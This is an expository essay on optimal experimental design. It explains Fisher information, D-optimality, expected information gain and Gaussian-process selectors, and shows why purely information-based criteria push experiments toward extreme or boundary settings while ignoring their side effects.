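# Why the most informative experiments tend to be extreme, and what that means for side effects

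## What it means to choose an experiment for its information

Optimal experimental design is a branch of statistics that deals with choosing which experiment to run. Experimenters can rarely try everything. A laboratory may have money for only forty assays, or an oil company for only three wells, so they have to choose which doses to test or where to drill. In optimal design, experimenters write down a mathematical model of what each candidate experiment might show, score each candidate, and run the one with the highest score. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) traces the field's uses from clinical trials to nuclear physics. It treats almost any source of data as an experiment, including a run of a computationally demanding simulation.

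The score used to choose an experiment very often measures only how much the experimenter can expect to learn. These scores tend to favour extreme settings, such as the highest dose or the strongest push, which can affect a patient or a machine as well as produce data. Explaining why the scores favour extremes takes a few definitions, which one toy experiment can illustrate.

### A dial and an unknown number

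Imagine a dial that sets how hard an experimenter pushes on some system. The experimenter turns it to a strength x, and an instrument returns a reading y:

y = θx + noise

Here θ (theta) is a fixed, unknown number, the system's response per unit of push. It might be how far a spring stretches per newton, or how much blood pressure changes per milligram of a drug. The noise is random error that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 at every setting. With the dial at 0, the reading is only noise and gives no information about θ.

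The setting x is the *design*, the part of the experiment that the experimenter controls. In this example it is also the *intervention strength*, meaning how far the experiment pushes the system from its usual state. Other designs consist of several settings, and some, such as the position of a thermometer, hardly push the system.

The *design region* is the set of permitted settings. If a dial can go anywhere from 0 to 10, then 0 and 10 are the region's *boundary* and everything between them is its *interior*. A person has to define the region, whether with a mechanical stop or two numbers in a configuration file. The region can also be a list of options. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for engineers who must choose from a fixed set of sensor positions, loads or test protocols.

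A *selector* is the procedure or program that scores the candidates in the region and returns the best one. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual loop: choosing the design with the highest score, running it, updating the model with the result, and repeating. A *one-step selector* scores only the next experiment, ignoring its effect on later ones.

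### Fisher information and D-optimality

One way to score a dial setting is by how well the reading would distinguish nearby values of θ. Suppose θ is either 2 or 2.1. At x = 1 the expected readings differ by 0.1, which is small compared with the noise, but at x = 10 they differ by 1, which is as much as the noise typically varies.

*Fisher information* makes this exact. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of the probability of a reading, differentiate it with respect to θ, square the result, and average over the readings that the model predicts. For the dial, the derivative is x(y − θx). The term in brackets is the noise, whose average square is 1, so the Fisher information is x². The obvious estimate of θ, y/x, has variance 1/x², the reciprocal of the Fisher information. Information from independent readings adds up, so one reading at strength 10 determines θ as precisely as a hundred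 readings at strength 1.

With more than one unknown, the single number becomes a table of numbers, the *information matrix* M. Suppose the instrument also has an unknown zero error a, so that y = a + θx + noise, and the experimenter takes two readings, at x₁ and x₂. M then has 2 and x₁² + x₂² on its diagonal and x₁ + x₂ in the other two places. The experimenter can't maximise a whole matrix, so has to reduce it to one number. A *D-optimal design* maximises the determinant of M, which here is (x₁ − x₂)². If both readings use the same setting, the determinant is zero, because readings at a single setting, however many, can't separate the zero error from the response.

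As Huan and colleagues explain, maximising the determinant of M gives the smallest joint region of uncertainty around the estimated parameters. Other criteria summarise M differently, such as A-optimality, which minimises the average variance of the estimates. A practical advantage of the determinant is that changing a parameter's units, for example from grams to kilograms, does not change the chosen design.

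In most nonlinear models, Fisher information depends on the true value of θ, so the experimenter needs to know θ to plan the experiment meant to estimate it. Experimenters usually deal with this by plugging in a best guess, planning for the worst case, or averaging over plausible values. Rainforth and colleagues point out that anyone who averages has already specified a Bayesian model, and may as well use a Bayesian score.

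### Expected information gain

A Bayesian experimenter begins with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs about θ before the experiment. For the dial, let the prior be a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After the reading, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, which is usually narrower.

*Entropy*, the measure of uncertainty from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, puts a number on the narrowing. For a bell curve, entropy depends only on the width, and halving the standard deviation removes exactly one bit. The information gain from a reading is the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Since the reading has not happened yet, the experimenter averages this difference over all the readings the model predicts, and the result is the *expected information gain*. The statistician Lindley proposed it as a measure of an experiment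 in 1956. In symbols:

Expected information gain at x = H(θ) − H(θ | y, x) = H(y | x) − H(y | θ, x) = I(θ; y | x)

H stands for entropy, and the vertical bar means "given". The first difference is the uncertainty about the parameter that the reading removes, on average. The second is the uncertainty about the reading that knowing the parameter would remove, on average. The two are always equal, and their common value I is the *mutual information* between parameter and data, the number of bits they share. A surprising reading can leave the experimenter less certain than before, but the average over readings cannot, so I is never negative. It is zero only when the reading is independent of θ.

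In the second difference, H(y | θ, x) is constant when the noise is the same at every setting, so the highest score goes to the experiment whose outcome is hardest to predict. Huan and colleagues call this special case maximum entropy sampling. It matters when the experiment is on a patient, because the score then favours the treatment whose effects are hardest to predict.

For the dial, the gain has a short formula. Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance its precision, and precisions add: the prior contributes 1 and the reading contributes its Fisher information, x². The posterior variance is therefore 1/(1 + x²). A bell curve with variance v has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πev) bits. Subtracting the posterior's entropy from the prior's cancels the constants and leaves

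Expected information gain at x = ½ log₂(1 + x²) bits

The other calculation gives the same answer. Before the experiment, the reading has variance x² + 1, of which noise contributes 1. Half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of total variance to noise variance is again ½ log₂(1 + x²).

| Dial setting x | Fisher information x² | Standard deviation of θ after the reading | Expected information gain (bits) |
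|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.32 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.10 | 3.33 |

Suppose the experimenter sets the dial to 3 and reads 4.2. The posterior mean is xy/(1 + x²), or 1.26, with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the reading had been −1, the mean would have been −0.3 and the standard deviation still 0.32. The experimenter therefore knows exactly how much narrower the posterior will be before turning the dial. This is because the model is linear and its distributions are Gaussian. In other models the information gain varies with the outcome, so the experimenter has to average it over the possible outcomes.

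Fisher information and expected information gain rank the dial settings identically because both rise with x². Huan and colleagues show that the two also agree for every linear model with a bell-curve prior and bell-curve noise, provided the D-optimal calculation adds the prior's precision to M. However, turning the dial from 5 to 10 quadruples the Fisher information but adds only about one bit to the expected information gain, and each further doubling of the setting adds about one more.

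Most real models have no formula this short, so a program estimates the gain by simulation. It draws a value of θ from the prior and simulates a reading at the candidate setting. It then divides the probability of that reading under the drawn θ by its probability averaged over the prior, and takes the logarithm. The estimate is the mean of this logarithm over many repetitions. Averaging over the prior usually needs a second round of simulation inside the first, which makes the method slow. Dinkel and colleagues reduce the computation by reusing the simulated values of θ and by dropping a candidate as soon as it looks clearly worse than the best one so far.

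The gain is a prediction from the experimenter's model, however the program computes it. If the real system stops responding above x = 5 and the model doesn't include that limit, the calculation will still give 3.33 bits at x = 10.

### Origins

The question of how to choose an informative experiment predates information theory. Kirstine Smith, a Danish doctoral student of Karl Pearson in London, asked how to place a limited number of observations so that they give "the maximum amount of knowledge". Smith (1918), in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values*, found the best placements for polynomial curves up to the sixth degree, judging each placement by its largest prediction error anywhere in the range. For a straight line with constant error, she put half the observations at each end. According to Lohr, in *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, the paper went largely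 unnoticed for forty years. By then Lindley had brought Shannon's measure into statistics, and soon afterwards Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that the determinant criterion and Smith's criterion lead to the same designs. Lindley's measure, the expected information gain, remained hard to compute for decades. Faster computers and better algorithms have changed that, and *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes the measure as widely adopted.

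### Where the consequences drop out

In decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, every combination of design x, reading y and truth θ has a utility u(x, y, θ), and the best design is the one with the highest average utility. Utility is much broader than information because it can include anything, such as the price of the reagents, a patient's nausea or a cracked beam.

Setting u to log p(θ | y, x) − log p(θ) gives the expected information gain. This u is the increase in the log probability that the experimenter assigns to the true value of θ. The design x then appears only inside probabilities, where it makes some readings more likely than others. The score therefore omits *side effects*, meaning any consequences of running an experiment other than the data it produces.

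Bernardo gave a practical reason for considering only information in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979): the textbook procedure requires a utility function, and scientists typically have no clear idea of theirs. Information is a reasonable substitute when the candidate experiments hardly differ in anything else, as with two schedules for pointing the same telescope. Lindley had explicitly intended it for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* notes that he later included the idea in a general theory of design with utilities. Others are also open about what they leave out. Ginebra's *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (2007) begins with the words "Setting aside experimental costs".

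The assumption is easiest to see in early work on machines that choose their own data. Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, asked how one should act "when the only goal is to learn as much as possible". His neural network picks its next training example, which he calls a query, such as a place to take a sensor reading over buried waste or a torque to apply to a robot arm. He mainly scored queries by how much they were expected to reduce the average variance of the network's predictions, a measure closely related to the scores above. His selector looked one step ahead.

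In one test, the network had to learn to predict the position of the tip of a simulated two-joint arm from its joint angles, and it could move the joints only a limited amount between queries. Cohn estimated that the network would need about 3,380 random examples to match the accuracy it reached with 100 chosen ones.

In defining the problem, Cohn assumed that every query has the same cost. He acknowledged that some learners must avoid "failure" states or perform well while they learn, and that the selection criterion could include such additional costs, but he placed them beyond the scope of the paper. The assumption is close to true for a simulated arm, since a violent movement takes about as much computing time as a gentle one and breaks nothing, but a violent movement could damage the gears of a real arm.

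If a reading takes the same resources at every setting of the dial, then a reading at strength 10 gives 2.83 more bits than a reading at strength 1 for the same resources. Two laboratories could have the same prior, noise and equation, y = θx + noise, while x is the brightness of a lamp shining on a sheet of glass in one and the dose of a drug given to a volunteer in the other. Both selectors would compute ½ log₂(1 + x²) and rank the settings identically, because the formula depends only on the prior and the probabilities of the readings.

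Adding a sensor for the harm does not fix this by itself. Rainforth and colleagues follow the convention of treating every auxiliary recording as part of the outcome y. If the second laboratory logged the volunteer's heart rate alongside the main reading, the score would change only to the extent that heart rate carries information about θ. If a dangerous heart rate were good evidence about θ, recording it would raise the score of the doses that produce it.

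## Working out where the criterion sends a simple experiment

When a model is linear in the settings, an experimenter can often predict the selector's choice by hand. The earlier instrument with an unknown zero error has the model y = a + θx + noise. Suppose its dial runs from −1 to 1, the noise has variance σ² at every setting, and the experimenter has ten runs to estimate the slope θ.

Fitting a line by least squares gives a slope estimate with variance σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances between the ten settings and their average. With five runs at each end, every setting is 1 away from the average of 0, so S is 10 and the variance is 0.100σ². Spacing the runs evenly from −1 to 1 gives an S of 4.07 and a variance of 0.245σ². The experimenter would have to repeat the evenly spaced set about two and a half times, for a total of about 25 runs, to match the variance of the first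 plan.

No other arrangement beats five runs at each end. If nine of the settings are fixed, S is an upward-opening parabola in the tenth, so its highest value within the range is at −1 or 1. The same holds for each run, so all ten belong at the ends. With k runs at one end and 10 − k at the other, S is 4k(10 − k)/10, which is largest when k is 5. Nine runs at one end and one at the other give an S of 3.6, which is worse than even spacing. The determinant of the information matrix is 10 × S, so the five-and-five plan is also the D-optimal design.

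### A check for any proposed design

Sliding runs about by hand soon becomes impractical in larger models. Kiefer and Wolfowitz supplied a check that works for any model that is linear in its parameters, and it needs only one function. Let f(x) be the list of quantities that multiply the unknown parameters. For the line, 1 multiplies a and x multiplies θ, so f(x) = (1, x). Let M be the information matrix per run, with the noise variance left out, and define

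d(x) = f(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ f(x)

After N runs, the fitted response at setting x has variance σ²d(x)/N, so a larger d(x) means a less precise prediction. By Kiefer and Wolfowitz's equivalence theorem, a design is D-optimal exactly when the maximum of d(x) over the design region equals p, the number of parameters.

The proof considers what happens when the experimenter moves a tiny share of the runs to some setting x. The logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate d(x) − p. If d(x) exceeds p anywhere, moving a small share of runs there raises the determinant, so the design was not optimal. If d(x) never exceeds p, no small move helps, and no large move does either, because the logarithm of the determinant is a concave function of the shares. The average of d(x) over a design's own runs is always p, so if the peak of d(x) is p, d(x) must equal p at every setting the design uses.

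For the line with half the runs at each end, M is the identity matrix and d(x) = 1 + x². The maximum is 2, at both ends, which equals the number of parameters in the line, so the design passes. For the ten evenly spaced runs, d(x) = 1 + 2.45x², which reaches 3.45 at the ends. This exceeds 2, so the design fails, and the experimenter should move runs toward the ends, where d(x) is largest.

Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend using the theorem to test guesses. The experimenter guesses the general form of the design, finds the best version of it, and then checks d(x) over the whole region. The theorem applies to designs expressed as shares of runs, so an experimenter with eleven runs has to round, but the loss from rounding shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of runs.

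The same function also shows which run a one-step selector will choose. With equal noise at every setting, the selector picks the run whose outcome is hardest to predict, which in a linear model is the run where the predicted response has the highest variance. For the line, this variance is an upward-opening parabola in x, so the next run always goes to an end of the range, whatever the earlier readings were. *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (Pronzato, 2008) describes a similar algorithm by Fedorov and Wynn, which starts from any workable design, finds the peak of d(x), shifts some weight there, and repeats until the peak is close to p.

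### Why several factors lead to corners

Suppose the experimenter controls three settings, such as temperature, pressure and flow rate, each scaled to run from −1 to 1, so that the permitted region is a cube. If the response is linear in all three, d(x) is convex, meaning that its graph curves upward along any straight path through the cube, so it is highest at one of the path's ends. From any point inside the cube, the experimenter can move the temperature to whichever limit gives the higher d(x), then do the same for pressure and flow rate. None of these moves lowers d(x), and the last one ends at a corner. Adding a term for the product of two settings doesn't change this, because the model is still linear in each setting when the others are held fixed.

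Harman, Filová and Rosa (2023) work through this three-factor model in *The Polytope of Optimal Approximate Designs*. One D-optimal design spreads the runs equally over all eight corners of the cube. M is again the identity matrix, so d(x) = 1 + x₁² + x₂² + x₃². This equals 4, the number of parameters, at every corner, but 2 at the middle of a face and 1 at the centre of the cube.

The experimenter can do equally well with only four corners. One such set contains the corner where all three settings are low and the three corners where exactly two are high, so it leaves out the corner where all three are high. If maximum temperature, pressure and flow together could burst a vessel, the experimenter can avoid that combination and lose nothing by the D-optimal criterion. However, a selector that scores only information gives the same score to the four-corner set that includes the dangerous combination.

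Pronzato's example of a two-pan balance shows how much corners can improve precision. An experimenter wants to find the weights of eight objects. In each weighing, an object can sit on the left pan (+1), sit on the right pan (−1) or stay off the balance (0). Weighing the objects one at a time takes eight weighings and estimates each weight with variance σ². If all eight objects are on the balance in every weighing, eight suitably chosen arrangements reduce the variance to σ²/8. Weighing the objects one at a time would take 64 weighings to reach the same precision. The better plan uses corners of an eight-dimensional cube, and it also puts the heaviest possible load on the balance. Pronzato notes that the balance must be able to carry all the objects at once, and that the advantage would shrink if the measurement error grew with the load.

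*Locally D-optimal Designs for Non-linear Models on the k-dimensional Ball* (Radloff and Schwabe, 2018) shows that the runs still belong on the boundary when the region is a ball and has no corners, because surface points can improve on any design that uses an interior point. This result covers linear models and some nonlinear ones, such as models of counts, but interaction or squared terms can lead to interior points or more complicated designs. For yes-or-no outcomes that depend on two factors, *Analytic solutions for D-optimal factorial designs under generalized linear models* (Tong, Volkmer and Yang, 2014) gives an exact condition for when the four corners of a rectangle are enough.

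For a region of another shape, a drawing can replace much of the calculation. Pronzato explains that finding the D-optimal design for a linear model is equivalent to finding the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the region. With two factors and an unknown baseline, the experimenter can sketch the permitted region, draw the smallest ellipse around it, and place the runs at points where the ellipse touches the region.

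### Curved models keep some runs inside

With five runs at each end of the range and none in between, an experimenter cannot tell whether the true response is straight or curved, because the fitted line passes exactly through the average reading at each end either way. Pronzato warns that optimal designs tend to repeat the same few settings, so errors in the model go undetected. An experimenter who suspects a curve has to include it in the model.

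For a polynomial of degree m on [−1, 1], the D-optimal design puts equal shares of the runs at the two ends and, when m is 2 or more, at the points inside the interval where the slope of the Legendre polynomial of degree m is zero. (Legendre polynomials are a standard sequence that begins 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2.) *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable*, a short reference sheet, tabulates these points and cites a 1958 paper by Guest. By the equivalence theorem, they match the placements that Smith found in 1918.

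| Degree of polynomial | Settings of the D-optimal design | Share of runs at each setting | Share of runs at the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1, 0, 1 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 3 | −1, −0.447, 0.447, 1 | 1/4 | 50% |
| 4 | −1, −0.655, 0, 0.655, 1 | 1/5 | 40% |

The check confirms the first row. For a parabola with a third of the runs at each of −1, 0 and 1, d(x) = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²). This equals 3, the number of parameters, at the three chosen settings and is lower everywhere else in the range. The design includes a middle setting because readings at only two settings can't determine a parabola's three unknowns. The design for every degree still includes both ends, so a more flexible polynomial reduces the share of extreme runs but doesn't eliminate them.

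One of Pronzato's examples shows the same pattern in medicine. A patient receives a fixed infusion of a drug, and the experimenter chooses when to take eight blood samples over 720 minutes to estimate four unknown quantities. A conventional schedule takes them at 5, 10, 30, 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 minutes. The D-optimal schedule takes two samples at each of 1, 10, 74 and 720 minutes, where 1 and 720 are the earliest and latest permitted times. It gives much more precise estimates, but four distinct times for four unknowns leave no way to test the model. The extreme times don't expose the patient to any more of the drug, because the infusion is the same under both schedules, so a setting can be at the limit of its permitted range without being a strong intervention.

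### Without limits there is no best experiment

All these designs depend on the permitted region, which is the only thing in these models that keeps the selector from choosing stronger and stronger interventions. If the dial runs from −L to L, ten runs split between the ends estimate the slope with variance σ²/(10L²). Each doubling of L divides the variance by four, so no value of L is best. The Bayesian score for the dial, ½ log₂(1 + x²), grows more slowly but also without limit. A program that maximises these scores over an unlimited region will return an error, or whatever large number it had reached when it stopped searching.

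This makes mistakes in specifying the region serious. Suppose someone types a list of permitted settings from −1.0 to 1.0 and enters the last one as 10. The D-optimal design for a straight line splits the runs equally between the lowest and highest settings, so it would put half of them at 10.

A response that levels off doesn't always remove the need for limits. Suppose an experiment has a yes-or-no outcome whose probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve. With one setting, very high or low values make the outcome nearly certain, so they carry little information. With more than one setting, limits on the region are necessary again. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) gives an example with two settings whose effects are equal. If the experimenter raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, the effects cancel and the probability stays at one half, however extreme they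 become.

### Exchanging strength for repetition

Tighter limits require more runs. In the dial model, where one run at strength 10 is as informative as a hundred runs at strength 1, halving the maximum strength quadruples the number of runs needed for the same precision.

Whether the gentler plan is also safer depends on how harm grows with strength. The table compares plans that estimate θ equally well, first when harm is proportional to x and then when it is proportional to x³. The units are arbitrary.

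| Strength x | Runs needed | Total harm if each run does harm x | Total harm if each run does harm x³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 500 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If harm is proportional to strength, as with a toxin that accumulates, a hundred gentle runs do ten times the harm of one strong run. If harm grows with the cube of strength, they do a tenth of the harm. The two plans do equal harm when harm grows with the square of strength, because information grows at that rate too. If a beam cracks only above strength 8, only the strong run cracks it.

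The exchange also assumes that the noise is independent from run to run and equally large at every strength. If the standard deviation of the noise rises in proportion to x, a run at 10 carries no more information than a run at 1. But repetition can't average away an error that is the same in every reading. Suppose the readings share an unknown offset with standard deviation 0.2, which the experimenter doesn't measure separately. The estimate of θ then has a variance of 0.05 after a hundred runs at strength 1, compared with about 0.01 after a single run at strength 10.

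Truck engineers face a real version of the dial. Loading and unloading can change the mass of a heavy off-road truck by as much as 30 tons, which affects braking and the risk of rollover. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation*, estimate the mass from Newton's second law, with force equal to mass times acceleration plus noise. Here acceleration is x and mass is θ, so the information is proportional to the sum of the squared accelerations. Of four ordinary drives, each with an acceleration phase and a slowing phase, two gave estimates close to the true mass and two gave poor ones. Wang and colleagues think the good drives benefited from stronger acceleration and larger changes in speed.

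Their method bounds acceleration and speed, then searches for the quickest or shortest drive that reaches a required accuracy. They tested it on a Scania truck with two different payloads, and the planned drives met the accuracy requirement. Asking for enough accuracy, rather than as much as possible, departs from the pure information criterion, since the drive can end once the target is met.

### Inputs that vary over time

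A drive is a sequence of settings, one for each moment. Suppose a controller sets an input at 100 moments, each time between −1 and 1. The signal is then a point in a 100-dimensional cube, whose corners are the signals that use only the values −1 and 1. By the same argument that led to corners with three factors, the most informative signal in many linear systems jumps back and forth between its two extremes.

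In *A case study in ensemble optimal control for Bayesian input design*, Sacchelli and Scagliotti (2025) derive this for a linear system whose noisy output the experimenter averages over time. After some simplification, the quantity to maximise is the sum over time of ψ(t)u(t), where u(t) is the input and ψ(t) measures how strongly an input at time t would shift the averaged output in the direction most informative about the parameters. The problem has a solution only if u is limited, and the best input then stays at full strength with the same sign as ψ, switching whenever ψ changes sign. Control engineers call such a signal "bang-bang". *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers bang-bang inputs, usually with two levels, alongside inputs that may vary continuously.

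*Adaptive Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification with Operational Constraints* (Hu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea partly to a 1971 paper by Arimoto and Kimura. The idea applies to two standard kinds of model, those whose output is a weighted sum of recent inputs and those whose output depends on its own recent values. When the input's amplitude is limited, the optimal adaptive designs for these models are two-level sequences.

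The best signal has two levels, but the engineer still has to decide when to switch between them. With 100 moments there are 2¹⁰⁰ two-level signals, or about 10³⁰. *Semidefinite relaxations in optimal experiment design* (2015) notes that the amplitude-limited problem is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and uses approximations that also bound how far a signal can be from the best. Engineers often settle for a pseudorandom binary sequence, a predetermined two-level signal whose switching looks random. According to Hu and colleagues, such sequences are nearly optimal for a wide class of linear systems.

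Pronzato shows that if the engineer limits the signal's average power instead of its amplitude, an optimal input can consist of a few pure sine waves, with no more frequencies than there are parameters in the part of the model that links input to output. This input is extreme in a different way, because it concentrates the power on the few most informative frequencies. That could be a problem if one of them makes a structure resonate.

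Limiting the input also doesn't directly limit what happens to the system. If a motor limited to one newton pushes a stationary one-kilogram trolley along a frictionless track at full strength for ten seconds, the trolley travels 50 metres and reaches 10 metres per second, although the input never leaves its permitted range. Sacchelli and Scagliotti note that their switching inputs can drive the system's state to large values, especially when the experiment is long or the input limit is high. They therefore subtract a penalty for large states from the objective. The best input still spends time at its extremes, but it can now include stretches at intermediate values.

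### Signal, noise and the information they allow

Extreme settings help in these examples because they make the signal large compared with the noise. In the dial calculation, the gain was ½ log₂(V/σ²) bits, where V is the total variance of the reading. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (Doumbouya, Vidard and Zahm, 2026) extends this connection to nonlinear models by bounding the gain above and below. Each bound has a signal-to-noise ratio inside a logarithm.

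For one unknown with a standard bell-curve prior, and one reading with bell-curve noise of variance 1, the simplest form of their result is

½ log₂(1 + L²/(1 + h)) ≤ expected information gain ≤ ½ log₂ V

L is the average slope of the reading as a function of θ, and h is the variance of that slope over the prior. In the dial model the slope is x for every θ, so L = x, h = 0 and V = 1 + x². Both bounds then equal ½ log₂(1 + x²), which is the exact answer.

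The gap between the bounds grows as the model becomes less linear. Suppose the reading is x(θ + θ²/2) plus noise. At x = 10 the lower bound is 0.50 bits and the upper bound is 3.62. Increasing x further raises the upper bound, but the lower bound never exceeds half a bit, so the bounds alone can't show that a stronger push would yield much information in this model. Doumbouya and colleagues also give sharper bounds that take more computation. The main practical advantage of the bounds is speed, because a program can compute the necessary matrices once and then compare many designs without rerunning the simulation.

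The upper bound can help an experimenter decide whether a gentler experiment could be enough. To get 2 bits from one reading, V must be at least 16 times the noise variance, so the part of V that comes from the signal must be at least 15 times the noise variance. If a proposed gentle experiment falls short of this, no analysis of that one reading will yield 2 bits. But the experimenter can raise the signal-to-noise ratio without increasing the experiment's strength. In the dial model, an instrument whose noise has a tenth of the standard deviation gives as much information at strength 1 as the original instrument gives at strength 10. In the problem that Doumbouya and colleagues study, the designer chooses which measurements to collect from a system, so placing sensors well can improve the signal-to-noise ratio.

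## Predicting the choice when the model is flexible or learned

The best designs for straight-line models put runs at the ends or corners of the region, "for better or worse", in the words of *Chapter 6 Model-based Design for GPs*, from Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*. An experimenter who wants to avoid this could use a model that can take almost any shape, but the selector will often still choose runs at the edge, for a different reason.

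### Uncertainty without a slope

A *Gaussian process* is a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, and it quantifies the uncertainty at every input. The experimenter assumes only how closely the responses at two settings tend to resemble each other, not the function's shape. A formula called the *kernel*, k, gives the covariance between the two responses. In the most common kernels, this covariance depends only on the distance between the settings, and the *lengthscale* is the distance over which the resemblance fades.

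Before any data arrive, such a model is equally uncertain about every setting, so a strong push promises no more information than a weak one. Each reading then lowers the uncertainty around it. The variance that remains at setting x, the *posterior variance*, is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here k(x, x) is the variance before any data, kₓ lists the covariances between x and the settings already tried, K holds the covariances among those settings, and σ² is the noise variance. One more reading at x has an expected information gain of

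½ log₂(1 + s²(x)/σ²) bits

This is the dial formula from earlier with s²(x)/σ² in place of x². It increases with s²(x), so when the noise is equal everywhere, a one-step selector measures where the model's error bars are widest.

Suppose a dial runs from 0 to 4. The variance before any data is 1 at every setting, the noise variance is 0.01, and the kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two settings. The experimenter has already taken readings at 1 and 3.

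| Setting | Distance to nearest reading | Posterior variance s² | Expected gain from a new reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.36 | 2.60 |

Settings 0, 2 and 4 are each one unit from the nearest reading, and a reading at that distance removes about 0.36 of the variance. The middle setting has a reading one unit away on each side, and together they remove 0.64. Each end has only one reading that close, and the other is three units away, too far to help much. The selector therefore chooses an end. The two ends tie, even if 0 means a machine is switched off and 4 is its highest setting.

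In the straight-line model the next run always goes to an end, but here the choice depends on where the earlier readings are. If they had been at 0.5 and 3.5, the variance would be 0.23 at the ends and 0.79 in the middle, so the selector would choose the middle. You can predict the choice by finding the largest gap between readings, counting a gap beside an edge as wider than it is. With this kernel, an edge setting one unit from its nearest reading is about as uncertain as the middle of a gap 2.6 units wide.

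The values of the readings don't appear in the formula for s²(x). Suppose x is a pressure and the reading at 3 shows that a vessel is close to bursting. The variance at 4 is still 0.63, and the selector still ranks 4 joint first. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that as long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, a program could compute the whole sequence of experiments before the first one is run. This is a weakness in a selector, but it lets a reviewer list every setting in the sequence before approving the first. Software often re-estimates the lengthscale after each reading, so the data can influence later choices, but only by changing the assumed smoothness everywhere at once.

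### Why corners are worse

Each setting at its limit roughly halves the amount of the region near a point. In a square, a point at the middle of a side has about half as much of the region around it as an interior point, and a corner has about a quarter. With D settings, a corner has about 1/2ᴰ, or 1/64 for six settings. Fewer past experiments can fall near a corner, so the variance there stays high.

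Jarl and colleagues tested this explanation on the surface of a sphere, which has no boundary. There, the information-gain selector and a rule that always picks the point farthest from all earlier ones reconstructed an unknown function almost equally well. On a square or a cube, the information-gain selector could do worse than a Sobol sequence, a fixed pattern that spreads points evenly without using a model. The selector put 56–58% of its points within 0.05 of a side of a unit square and 84–99% within 0.05 of a face of a unit cube, compared with 20% and 27% for the Sobol sequence.

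Researchers had noticed the crowding long before, when placing sensors. Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, used temperature data from 54 sensors in an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. They found that a common method, which adds each sensor where the model is most uncertain, places sensors far apart along the border. A sensor provides information about the area around it, but part of the area around a border sensor lies outside the region, where the information isn't useful.

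Krause and colleagues found this surprising, because the method seems to have the right aim. The uncertainty that remains at the places without sensors equals the total uncertainty minus the joint uncertainty of the places with sensors:

H(unsensed | sensed) = H(all) − H(sensed)

Putting sensors in the most uncertain places should therefore leave the least total uncertainty across the places without sensors. But a place no longer counts toward that total once it has a sensor, so putting one at an isolated border location lowers the total even if its readings reveal almost nothing about anywhere else.

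Krause and colleagues preferred to maximize the mutual information between places with sensors and places without them, a criterion Caselton and Zidek had proposed in 1984. It scores a sensor only on how much it reveals about other places. Finding the best set of positions is NP-complete, but Krause and colleagues gave a fast approximation that guarantees about 63% of the best possible score. In their tests, sensors placed this way gave better predictions than sensors placed by uncertainty alone.

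### Testing a selector before it has any data

The readings don't affect the posterior variance, so an experimenter can measure which experiments a criterion tends to choose without running any of them. Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund (2026) did this in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes*. They scaled each setting to run from 0 to 1, placed 50 imaginary past experiments at random, and recorded how far the criterion's next choice was from the nearest face. Repeating this for 1,000 random sets gave a distribution of distances, which they call the *selection profile*. They measured the profile in two, three, four and six dimensions.

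Points chosen uniformly at random would also land near a face fairly often, because much of a cube's volume is there. In a unit cube with D dimensions, the share within a distance t of a face is 1 − (1 − 2t)ᴰ. For t = 0.05, this is 19% in two dimensions and 47% in six. Bånkestad and colleagues corrected for this when they compared three criteria.

Points chosen by one-point information gain concentrated at the boundary in every dimension and at every lengthscale tested. In two dimensions, they clustered at the corners.

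Scoring a reading by the total variance it would remove across the whole region moved the choices to a band just inside the boundary. Predictions at an edge setting are uncertain, but a reading there improves predictions for settings on one side only. In the dial example, a reading at 2 would lower the average variance across the range by 0.12, compared with 0.07 for a reading at 0, so this criterion would choose the middle over the ends. In two dimensions, it picked settings within 0.05 of the boundary about as often as chance would, and in three or more dimensions it almost never picked them.

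The third criterion, *expected predictive information gain*, averages how much a reading would reveal about the response at other settings. Its choices lay farther from the boundary, and almost none were within 0.05 of it in any dimension. In six dimensions its profile was essentially the same as that for total variance removed. Geometry still determines these choices, since neither criterion uses information about where the real function changes most, but it no longer places them at the edge.

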